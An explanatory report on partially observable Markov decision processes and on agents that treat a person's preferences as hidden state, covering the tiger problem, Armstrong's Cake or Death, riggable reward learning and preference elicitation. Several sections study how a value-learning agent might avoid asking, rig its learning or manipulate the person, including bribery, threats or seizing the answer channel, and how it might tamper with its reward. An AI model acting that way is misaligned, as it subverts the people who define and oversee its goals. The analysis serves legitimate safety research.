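# Partially observable Markov decision processes for agents that must learn others' preferences

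## What is a partially observable Markov decision process?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of the world. At each step the agent takes an action, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but does not fully reveal it. The agent uses its past actions and observations to work out how probable each state is, then chooses its next action based on those probabilities. Engineers and operations researchers developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s for problems such as deciding when to repair a machine whose output does not reveal its exact condition. Spaan's handbook chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists later uses in robot navigation, medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and the management of invasive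 species. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) proposes treating what another person wants as part of the hidden state.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels and sensors are unreliable, so it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor but unable to tell which. Sometimes the robot can act as if its most likely location were the true one, but sometimes it does better to go and read a sign on the wall first, even though this takes time. POMDP theory specifies precisely when reading the sign is worth it.

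### Utility and the Markov decision process

In decision theory, an outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is. An agent can rarely choose an outcome directly. Instead, it chooses an action that could lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. The action's expected utility is the sum of these outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose a gamble has a 0.85 probability of an outcome with utility 10 and a 0.15 probability of one with utility −100. Its expected utility is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility turns it down if doing nothing has utility 0, even though the gamble would probably turn out well.

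A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this idea from one choice to a sequence of choices. Utility now arrives in instalments, the rewards, and each action affects both the present reward and the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The model has four parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
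- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Knowing earlier states as well would not improve predictions of either.

The agent should maximise its total expected reward. If it has a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, it can add the rewards up. If it goes on indefinitely, the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is to multiply the reward received t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. We can interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, because the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

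A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. To find the best one, it helps to define V(s), the largest expected discounted reward that the agent can obtain from state s onwards. This value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) }, with the sum over all next states s′.

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the average value of the states it leads to. An agent that knows V acts optimally by picking the maximising action at every step. With an infinite horizon, the same policy is best at all times because the expected time remaining is always the same. With a finite horizon, the best action also depends on how many steps remain, and on the last step the agent need only consider the immediate reward.

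### Hiding the state

All this assumes that the agent sees which state it is in. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) explains the case where it doesn't by extending an older picture of an MDP, in which a frog jumps from lily pad to lily pad. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, so the frog no longer knows which pad it is on, though it can gather some information before it jumps.

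Formally, a POMDP keeps S, A, T, R and the discount factor or horizon, and adds two components:

- a set Ω of observations that the agent can receive;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after it has taken action a and the world has moved to state s′.

The agent also starts with a probability distribution over the states. It knows every component of the model and is uncertain only about the state. Monahan distinguishes POMDPs on this basis from the related literature on Bayesian control, in which the decision maker may not know the transition probabilities.

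The definition does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because, in general, every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later and uses energy, while one that drives forward and crashes learns that the corridor was a dead end. Whether an action is informative depends entirely on the observation probabilities, and the agent weighs the information it may gain and the reward it may earn on a single scale.

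An agent needs memory to behave well. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices would help it escape the resulting loops, but only a little. In principle, it could store the complete record of its actions and observations, and its policy would then be a rule that maps records to actions. But the record grows with every step, and planning for every possible record soon becomes unmanageable. The agent can instead base its choices on its belief.

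### The belief and its update

A belief b is a probability distribution over states, and b(s) is the probability that the world is in state s given everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief b′ follows from elementary probability in two steps.

First the agent predicts. It was in state s with probability b(s), and from there the action leads to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), so before it looks, the probability of s′ is

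Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Then it corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the predicted probability of each s′ by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The denominator Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of observing o, which is the numerator added up over all s′.

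Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the agent stays where it is if the move would take it into a wall. At the start it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would probably be at the goal now, so that start becomes less likely and the new belief is (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although its two observations were identical.

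The update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the agent can discard the record once it has computed the belief. It loses nothing by doing so because, under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends on the past only through the present state. The probability of any future course of events, under any plan, is therefore an average over present states weighted by the belief. If two different histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same prospects after both, and the same plan is best. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

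An agent that kept only the most probable state could not tell whether it was 51% or 99% sure of that state, and these two levels of confidence often call for different actions.

### Planning over beliefs

Since the belief carries all the relevant information, and since the agent always knows its own belief, the POMDP turns into an ordinary, fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. In this belief MDP, the reward for action a at belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The transitions come from the update rule. If τ(b, a, o) stands for the updated belief, then action a takes the agent from b to τ(b, a, o) with probability Pr(o | a, b). The Bellman equation becomes

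V(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(τ(b, a, o)) }.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the reward in this equation, which is averaged over the agent's belief, is the true expected reward if the agent's model of transitions and observations is correct, because the belief then equals the true probabilities of the states. They are responding to the concern that the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. The agent cannot choose a flattering belief, because the update rule determines what it believes.

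There is a price for the conversion. Even with two hidden states there are infinitely many beliefs, and nobody can list a value for each. What makes the problem tractable at all is the shape of the value function. With t steps to go, a complete plan is what Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree: it names a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on for t levels. If the world starts in state s, following the tree p has some definite expected value, αₚ(s). The agent does not know s, so for the agent the tree is worth

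Vₚ(b) = Σₛ b(s) αₚ(s).

Abel and colleagues describe the same calculation as an exhaustive way to evaluate a policy, which finds the policy's value from each hidden state and then weights those values by the belief. The result is linear in b, so its graph is a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1 when there are two states, and a plane over a triangle when there are three. For a finite horizon the number of trees is finite, and the optimal value at b is the value of the best tree there. The value function is therefore the upper surface of finitely many lines or planes, which makes it piecewise linear (made of straight or flat pieces) and convex (it bends only upwards). A finite list of vectors αₚ describes it exactly, and the agent can drop every tree that is not the best at any belief.

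With an infinite horizon, the value function stays convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces. The value function for a long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as one likes.

The convexity reflects the value of knowing the state. Near the corners of the belief space, the agent is nearly certain of the state and can choose an action that suits it, while in the middle it generally does worse because it must choose an action that is tolerable across several states. An observation that leaves the state unchanged can move the belief, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one. Because the value function is convex, the average value at the new beliefs is at least the value at the old belief. If the observation carries no penalty, it therefore never lowers the expected reward of an agent whose model is correct.

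The best action can nevertheless vary with the belief in surprising ways. Monahan describes a problem in which the decision maker may stop and collect a reward of uncertain quality, pay for an imperfect test of it, or pass it up and wait for the next. As the probability of a good reward rises, the optimal action can change from wait to test, wait, test, wait and finally stop, instead of following the expected order of wait, test and stop.

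### Origins

According to Monahan, Shiryaev and Dynkin were the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information about the state, and Drake built the first explicit POMDP. Åström (1965) treated the finite-horizon problem as one of stochastic control in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and examined the convexity of the loss function in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968). In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed that the optimal payoff is piecewise linear and convex and used this property to develop an algorithm, with machine maintenance as their example. Sondik extended the approach to discounted costs without a final step in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the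 Infinite Horizon*. In some early applications, the hidden state was a person's mind. Monahan's survey includes a model by Smallwood in which a teacher cannot see whether a student has learned an item, and work by White on questionnaires whose respondents may not tell the truth. The model reached artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) presented it as a formal basis for planning in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. A longer article by Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998 made the model widely known in the field, and a small example from that article has become the standard illustration.

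### The tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and does not move the tiger. When it listens, the agent hears the growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

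The problem has two states, so a single number p, the probability that the tiger is on the left, describes the belief. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, which is −45 at the initial belief of 0.5. Listening is worth −1 whatever the belief, so an agent with one action left should listen unless it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The value function for this last step is −1 between the beliefs 0.1 and 0.9 and rises steeply on either side.

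Suppose that the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85,

and opening the right-hand door is now the gamble from the beginning of this section, with an expected reward of −6.5. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / 0.745, about 0.97, and opening becomes worth about 6.7. A growl on the right would instead have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters.

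| Lead of growls on one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | about 0.97 | about 6.7 |
| 3 | about 0.995 | about 9.4 |

The example makes it possible to put a number on what an observation is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it. For a single remaining choice, with U(a, b) as the expected reward of action a at belief b and bₒ as the belief after observation o, it is

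Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ U(a, bₒ) − maxₐ U(a, b).

Kaelbling and colleagues take the idea of the value of information from Howard, who introduced it in 1966. By the rule that goes with it, an agent should buy information only when its value exceeds its cost.

At the initial belief, the agent's best last action is worth −1. After one growl the belief is 0.85 or 0.15, both on the flat floor, where the best last action is still worth −1, so one growl has zero value. Two growls agree with probability 0.745, in which case the agent opens a door for an expected 6.7. Otherwise its best last action is again worth −1. The average is 4.72, which is 5.72 more than acting at the initial belief and well above the 2 in reward that the agent loses by listening twice. An agent that valued each observation only by its effect on the very next choice would assign no value to the first growl and miss the value of hearing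 two. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake because it computes the value of the 0.85 belief from everything the agent can still do, including listening again. Kaelbling and colleagues describe optimal behaviour in a POMDP as "something akin to" a value-of-information calculation, only more complex.

The best action also depends on how many steps remain. With two steps left, the agent should always listen first, even if it is nearly certain where the tiger is. Opening a door first would restart the problem, leaving the agent with one action and no idea where the new tiger is. It would then have to listen on the last step, when it could no longer use what it heard. Listening first and then opening a door incurs the same penalty for listening but lets the agent use the information. With four or more steps left, there is time for another round, and the agent should open a door immediately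 if its belief is strong enough.

With an unlimited, discounted future, the optimal policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two growls, then open the other door. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 can follow this policy by counting growls, without computing probabilities. It should not wait for more certainty, because the extra listening lowers its average reward. Without discounting, a round with a required lead of two takes about 2.7 listens and earns about 1.08 per step on average, counting the opening of the door as a step. Requiring a lead of three raises the expected reward for opening the door from 6.7 to 9.4, but a round then takes about 4.2 listens and the average drops to 0.98.

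The required lead depends on how accurately the agent hears. Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 and found that the agent then has to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before it should open a door. That lead brings the belief to about 0.96, slightly less than two growls gave at the higher accuracy. The counter also needs more positions, and no general formula bounds the memory that an optimal policy requires in terms of the size of the problem. For some POMDPs with an infinite horizon, including some with only two states, no finite amount of memory is enough.

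## How can another person's preferences be part of the hidden state?

In the tiger problem, the agent knows what it wants and is uncertain only about where the tiger is. An agent that acts for someone else may also be uncertain about what that person wants. A host fetching a drink for a guest may know everything about the kitchen and still not know whether the guest prefers tea or coffee. As in the tiger problem, the reward for each action depends on a fact the agent cannot see, and the agent can give up a little reward to find out more, in this case by asking.

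The assistant is the agent that acts on the person's behalf, and the preference parameter, θ, is the unobserved quantity that determines the person's utility function. For the host, θ has two possible values, one for each drink. The assistant assigns a probability to each value. If it must act once without learning anything first, it should choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each candidate utility function by its probability. When the assistant can ask first, its actions also affect these probabilities, and using the average carelessly can give it a reason not to ask.

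### Maximising a mixture of utility functions

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an early agent of this kind, which he called a value learner. Its designers tell it what counts as evidence about the right utility function, rather than giving it the function itself, and it learns and maximises that function as it goes. According to a comment in the forum thread *Value learners and wireheading*, the agent chooses by considering every possible future history of actions and observations and judging each by the mixture of utility functions it would hold if that history occurred.

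Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied a similar agent, which chooses the action

argmaxₐ Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σᵤ u(w) P(C(u) | w).

Here w is a possible world, meaning a complete course of events that includes whatever the agent asks and hears. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world given the agent's evidence e and its action a. C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function. The inner sum is therefore the average utility of w over the candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability, given w, that it is correct.

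Armstrong tests the rule on a problem called Cake or Death, named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One gives 1 for each cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other gives 1 for each person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also first ask which utility function is correct, without losing any utility, and the answer removes all its uncertainty.

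The first fault comes from a change to the formula that is small and, according to Armstrong, common. It replaces P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in a particular world, with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability given only the present evidence and the action. If the agent asks, it expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and to act on the answer. But it values both outcomes by its present, undecided mixture, in which a cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5. Asking is therefore worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. If it does not ask, it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5 under the same mixture, so it does not ask.

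The agent mistakenly judges what it will do after the answer by the values it held before the answer. By those earlier values, baking a cake is a poor decision, and the agent knows it will bake one if the answer is "cake", so it avoids asking. With the original formula, the cake counts for 1 in the world where the answer is "cake", and the three deaths count for 3 in the other. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

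The original formula still permits a second fault. Suppose the agent has worked out from other evidence that the answer will be "cake", but its rule for P(C(u) | w) changes the probabilities only when someone actually gives the answer. If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it does not ask, the probabilities stay even and it can kill three people for an expected 1.5, so it refuses to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it already knows.

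An agent with this incentive can do more than ask or keep quiet to arrive at the utility function that is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, ask a leading question, bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel and supply the answer itself.

Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action change the expected probability of any candidate. For every action a and every u,

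E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider the two moves equally likely. The agent that foresees "cake" breaks the rule, because asking would be certain to move the probability from 0.5 to 1.

The condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent does not yet know which option it can produce three of, though it will find out before it acts, and suppose it expects to hear that the hard option is the right one. Cake and death are still symmetrical, so the expected probability of each remains 0.5 whether the agent listens or not. But if it listens, it will have to produce one unit of the hard option, worth 1. If it doesn't, it can produce three of the easy option for an expected 1.5. It prefers not to listen. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it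 holds given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

If h is "death is easy", an agent that knows what it would hear must already consider death wrong in that case, whether or not it listens. Armstrong concludes that his formula and this condition together seem to remove the incentive to manipulate. He adds that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

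He then considers an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent also receives a constant adjustment, which subtracts what it expects to gain under v and adds what it would have expected under u if the change had failed. This cancels any advantage or disadvantage of the change, so the agent neither resists nor seeks it. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to ask about its values, and it may sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

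### Treating the true utility function as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues keep Armstrong's assumption that there is one correct utility function and that the agent can learn about it only indirectly. They call it the ethical utility function and place it in the hidden state of a POMDP. They offer this as an alternative to rule-based systems, which in their view cannot learn anything the designers left out of the rules.

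In the notation of the previous section, a hidden state is now a pair (s, θ), where s describes everything apart from the person's preferences. The model changes as follows:

- The transition probabilities move s to s′ as before and leave θ as it is.
- The reward function R(s, a, θ) gives the reward for action a in state s to a person with preference parameter θ.
- The observation model O(s′, θ, a, o) gives the probability of each answer or action o of the person, given the state and the preference parameter.

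The belief is a joint distribution over s and θ, and the ordinary update rule applies to it. If the agent can see s, and the changes in s do not themselves depend on θ, only the distribution over θ needs updating:

b′(θ) = O(s′, θ, a, o) b(θ) / Σ O(s′, θ*, a, o) b(θ*), with the sum over all possible values θ*.

The rest of the POMDP stays the same, and the Bellman equation over beliefs already determines when the assistant should ask about the person's preferences. The model assumes that these preferences stay fixed, and in particular that the assistant cannot influence them.

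The agent knows the reward function R and is uncertain about one of its arguments, so it does not have to receive rewards as signals. Abel and colleagues use this to answer Nick Bostrom's objection that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward signal instead of doing its task. They argue that the objection applies only to an agent that tries to maximise the reward events it observes. An agent that knows its reward function plans for outcomes to which the function assigns high reward, and changing a signal would not bring those outcomes about.

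They claim two differences from Armstrong's rule. The first is that the agent's objective stays the same over time, since an answer changes only what the agent expects the true utility function to return. They infer that the agent "cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information".

This removes the first fault. In the Bellman equation, the agent evaluates each later action at the belief it will hold when it takes that action, so its present and future selves agree about what it should do after each answer. But Armstrong points out that his original formula avoids this fault too, since the fault comes from the altered version. A constant objective also cannot explain why a POMDP agent avoids the second fault. The inner sum in Armstrong's formula assigns each world a fixed number. An agent can maximise this function and still refuse to ask, because in a world where nobody answers,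 three deaths count for 1.5.

The second difference is that the true utility function is a fact about the environment that affects what the agent observes. The agent therefore cannot predict an answer without also predicting the utility function behind it. In Cake or Death with reliable answers, the probability of hearing "cake" is

Pr(ans cake | ask, b) = 1 × b(cake) + 0 × b(death) = b(cake).

An agent that is certain it would hear "cake" is therefore already certain that cake is right. It bakes the cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking. If it can predict the answer for another reason, perhaps because the person says "cake" whatever they want, the observation model reflects that and the answer does not change the agent's belief.

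Armstrong's conditions now follow from probability theory. The agent's possible new beliefs about θ average out to its old one, as with any hidden state. The same holds when the agent conditions on any other fact h that its action cannot alter, because a single joint distribution covers both θ and h. A reply to Armstrong's earlier post *Cake, or death!* similarly suggested that the problem seems to go away if a "world" specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent could follow. The world then determines the answer the person would give, even if the agent never asks.

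The following table gives the expected utility of each choice in Cake or Death under the rules considered so far.

| How the agent chooses | Ask first | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Altered formula, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| Armstrong's formula, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Armstrong's formula, agent foresees "cake" but does not update | 1 | 1.5 |
| True utility as a hidden fact, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
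| True utility as a hidden fact, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1 |

An answer can still raise or lower the agent's expected utility. In the earlier case, the agent will learn which option is easy. If all four combinations of right and easy option are equally likely, an agent that doesn't ask anything will produce the easy option and expect 1.5. If it can also ask whether the right option is the easy one, it will produce three units when the answer is yes and one when it is no, for an average of 2. A "no" lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, but the agent is still better off for having asked, because the easy option would have been worth nothing in that case.

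### When is there a fact to learn?

The second difference holds only if the agent's way of learning corresponds to a hidden fact. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some assignment of reward functions to environments, combined with Bayesian updating about the environment, reproduces everything the agent would conclude from every history. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

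Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor according to what the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker is easier, with a reward of 10 against 1 for being a doctor. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what it believes about its parents:

- If it is certain that they agree, and considers both careers equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. There is a fact about which career the parents favour, and asking either parent reveals it.
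- If it considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But suppose that the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of banking if it asks her and certain of medicine if it asks him, so no single fact about that family could make both conclusions correct.
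- If it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

In the last case the child may accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never takes a course that is certain to leave it worse off under every reward function it might learn.

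They also built a small grid in which a simulated agent could go north to reach money, go south to reach a stethoscope, or visit a parent first. The rewards were again 10 and 1, and each turn subtracted 0.1 from the total. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It learned to go straight for the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, because "doctor" was correct. An agent that could use its knowledge of the parents' answer went straight to the stethoscope and received 0.9.

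Armstrong and colleagues describe both agents as operating in a POMDP whose belief either assigns all probability to one career or is evenly divided. The belief must come from a prior over a fixed fact and an observation model that connects the answers to that fact, and writing a problem as a POMDP does not ensure this. The faulty agent had a quantity labelled as a belief, but it did not reflect evidence the agent already had.

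When the parents may disagree, Armstrong and colleagues define the correct career as whatever the mother would say. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the faulty agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects a reward of 5.2, but its true average is 2.45 because he contradicts the mother half the time. An agent that treats the mother's opinion as the hidden state walks the extra distance to ask her and averages 5.0.

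They illustrate the point with an envelope. If an agent must maximise a reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it has a fact to discover. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. They propose that designers instead have the agent maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. This counterfactual gives the agent a fact to discover, as in the first case. The agent can still write its own message, but that tells it nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

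A hidden-fact agent can still have an incentive to gather information, and the model does not guarantee that it will use acceptable means. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses such agents with causal diagrams. Under its assumptions, their only reason to affect what the person tells them is to make it more informative about the person's true preferences. They therefore have no reason to coax a convenient answer out of the person, but they might still use forceful interrogation.

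According to the same paper, the designer must supply both the prior and the probabilities of the person's answers, because the agent never observes θ or the rewards that depend on it and so cannot check from its own data whether its observation model is correct. In Cake or Death, Abel and colleagues can simply stipulate the prior and these probabilities.

### Cake or Death as a decision problem

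Their version has three states: cake is right, death is right, and the problem has ended. The actions and rewards are the same as in Armstrong's problem. Baking and killing end the problem, while asking leaves the state unchanged and gives the true answer.

At the initial belief of 0.5, three policies are worth considering:

- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
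- Ask, then follow the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Asking is best, and the value of information is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The agent would ask as long as the penalty for asking was below 0.5.

How much the agent gains by asking depends on its belief. Let p be the probability that death is right. Baking is then worth 1 − p, killing 3p, and asking 1 + 2p. Without an answer, the agent should bake if p is below 0.25 and kill if it is above. At p = 0.25 it is indifferent between the two, even though it is 75% sure that killing is wrong. The value of information is highest there, at 0.75, and falls to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1.

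Real answers are less dependable. Suppose that the person gives the right answer with probability q, whichever utility function is correct, and that the agent can ask only once. If it follows the answer, it receives 1 with probability q when cake is right and 3 with probability q when death is right. At even odds, this is worth

0.5 × q × 1 + 0.5 × q × 3 = 2q.

Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so asking first is better only if q exceeds 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. After hearing "cake", the agent believes with probability q that cake is right, so baking is worth q and killing is worth 3(1 − q). Baking is therefore better only if q exceeds 0.75. If answers are right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), an agent that hears "cake" considers cake more likely to be right but still kills three people. Asking has no value in this case because the agent would kill whichever answer it heard.

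This threshold depends on how the utility functions are scaled. Multiplying a person's utility function by a positive constant does not change which gambles that person prefers, but it changes the function's influence in a weighted sum. If each utility function gave 1 for its best available outcome, killing and baking would each be worth 0.5 without an answer, and following the answer would be worth q, so any answer more reliable than a coin toss would be worth having. According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, an agent can maximise the weighted sum when its candidate reward functions share a cardinal scale, on which a difference of one unit means the same for all of them. It is often unclear how to construct such a scale. Placing the utility function in the hidden state does not solve this problem, because the reward function R(s, a, θ) must already give numbers that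 are comparable across values of θ.

### Burning Room

In Abel and colleagues' second problem, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The object could be a can of soda or a beloved pet, and the robot does not know whether the object matters more to the person than the robot does. The robot can take a short route, which leads through the fire if there is one, or a long route that avoids it. It can also ask the person first.

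Delivering the object safely gives a reward of 10 by the short route and 6 by the long route, because the person would rather have the object sooner. A destroyed object gives −10. Losing the robot gives −20 if the person values the robot more than the object, and −5 otherwise. Asking gives −0.5 and always produces a true answer. If there is a fire, the robot has a 0.7 probability of burning on the short route, and the object has a 0.05 probability of burning before the robot can reach it by the long route.

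Without a fire, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 6 whatever the person prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask. If there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7. They value the short route at −11 if the person prefers the robot and 6.5 if the person prefers the object. They conclude that the robot should ask first, then take the short route if the person prefers the object and the long route if the person prefers the robot.

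These values do not all follow from the stated rewards. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which counts the reward for the object only if it survives. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which counts that reward even if the object burns. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for a destroyed object. Including that penalty gives 5.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2.

Whether the robot should ask depends on the assumptions. The totals in the table below were calculated for this report from Abel and colleagues' rewards and probabilities, assuming a fire in the room, even odds on what the person prefers and no discounting. Abel and colleagues do not give totals at even odds.

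| Assumption | Long route | Short route, person prefers robot | Short route, person prefers object | Ask, then choose the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values as printed | 5.7 | −11 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Object saved even if the robot burns | 5.2 | −4 | 6.5 | 5.35 |
| Object saved only if the robot survives | 5.2 | −11 or less | −0.5 or less | 4.7 |

With the printed values and even odds, asking is worth −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5) / 2 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. If the object is safe even when the robot burns, and the penalty for a destroyed object counts, asking is better, at 5.35 versus 5.2. If the object is lost with the robot, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so the robot should never ask.

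The decision whether to ask is close. Before subtracting the 0.5 penalty for asking, the value of information is 0.4 with the printed values, 0.65 under the second assumption and zero under the third. Small changes to the robot's belief or the discount factor can also reverse the decision. With the printed values, asking is best if the robot's probability that the person prefers the object is between 0.625 and about 0.97, a range that includes odds of two to one. Under the second assumption, asking is best at even odds only if the discount factor is above about 0.974, because asking delays the reward for fetching the object by a step.

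So even when the robot is uncertain what a person wants, it should ask only if the value of the answer outweighs the downside of asking.

Abel and colleagues see this weighing of information against lost utility as a safeguard. They argue that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether the experiments are unethical, because it would lose too much utility by doing so. But the agent calculates the expected loss from its own belief about whether the experiments are wrong. Suppose the experiments have a utility of −1,000 if they are wrong and 0 if they are acceptable. At even odds, the agent expects to lose 500 by performing them. If its designers gave it a prior of 99.9% that they are acceptable, it expects to lose only 1 and would perform them for any information worth more than that.

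## How does the agent decide what to ask and when to stop asking?

The robot in Burning Room can ask only one question, and the answer gives it all the information it needs. Most systems that act for people must choose among many questions, each of which reveals a little and takes some of the person's time. These systems rarely need the whole utility function. An assistant looking for an apartment doesn't need the person's opinion of apartments that are not on the market, and some details would improve its choice too little to be worth a question. Researchers use the term preference elicitation for the process of drawing out the useful part of the utility function.

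Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, turns this process into a POMDP with the following parts:

- The hidden state is the user's utility function u, which gives each of n possible outcomes a number between 0 and 1. It never changes.
- The actions are queries and final decisions. A decision d leads to each outcome with a known probability and ends the process.
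- The observations are the user's answers, which are wrong at a known rate.
- A query q carries a penalty c(q) for the user's time and effort, and a decision earns its expected utility under u.

The preference parameter θ is here the utility function itself, and the belief b is a probability distribution over utility functions. If EU(d, b) is the expected utility of decision d at belief b, and b_r is the belief after answer r, the Bellman equation is

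V(b) = max { max_d EU(d, b), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, b) V(b_r) ] }.

The system stops asking when the value of deciding now is at least as large as the value of asking the best available question, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

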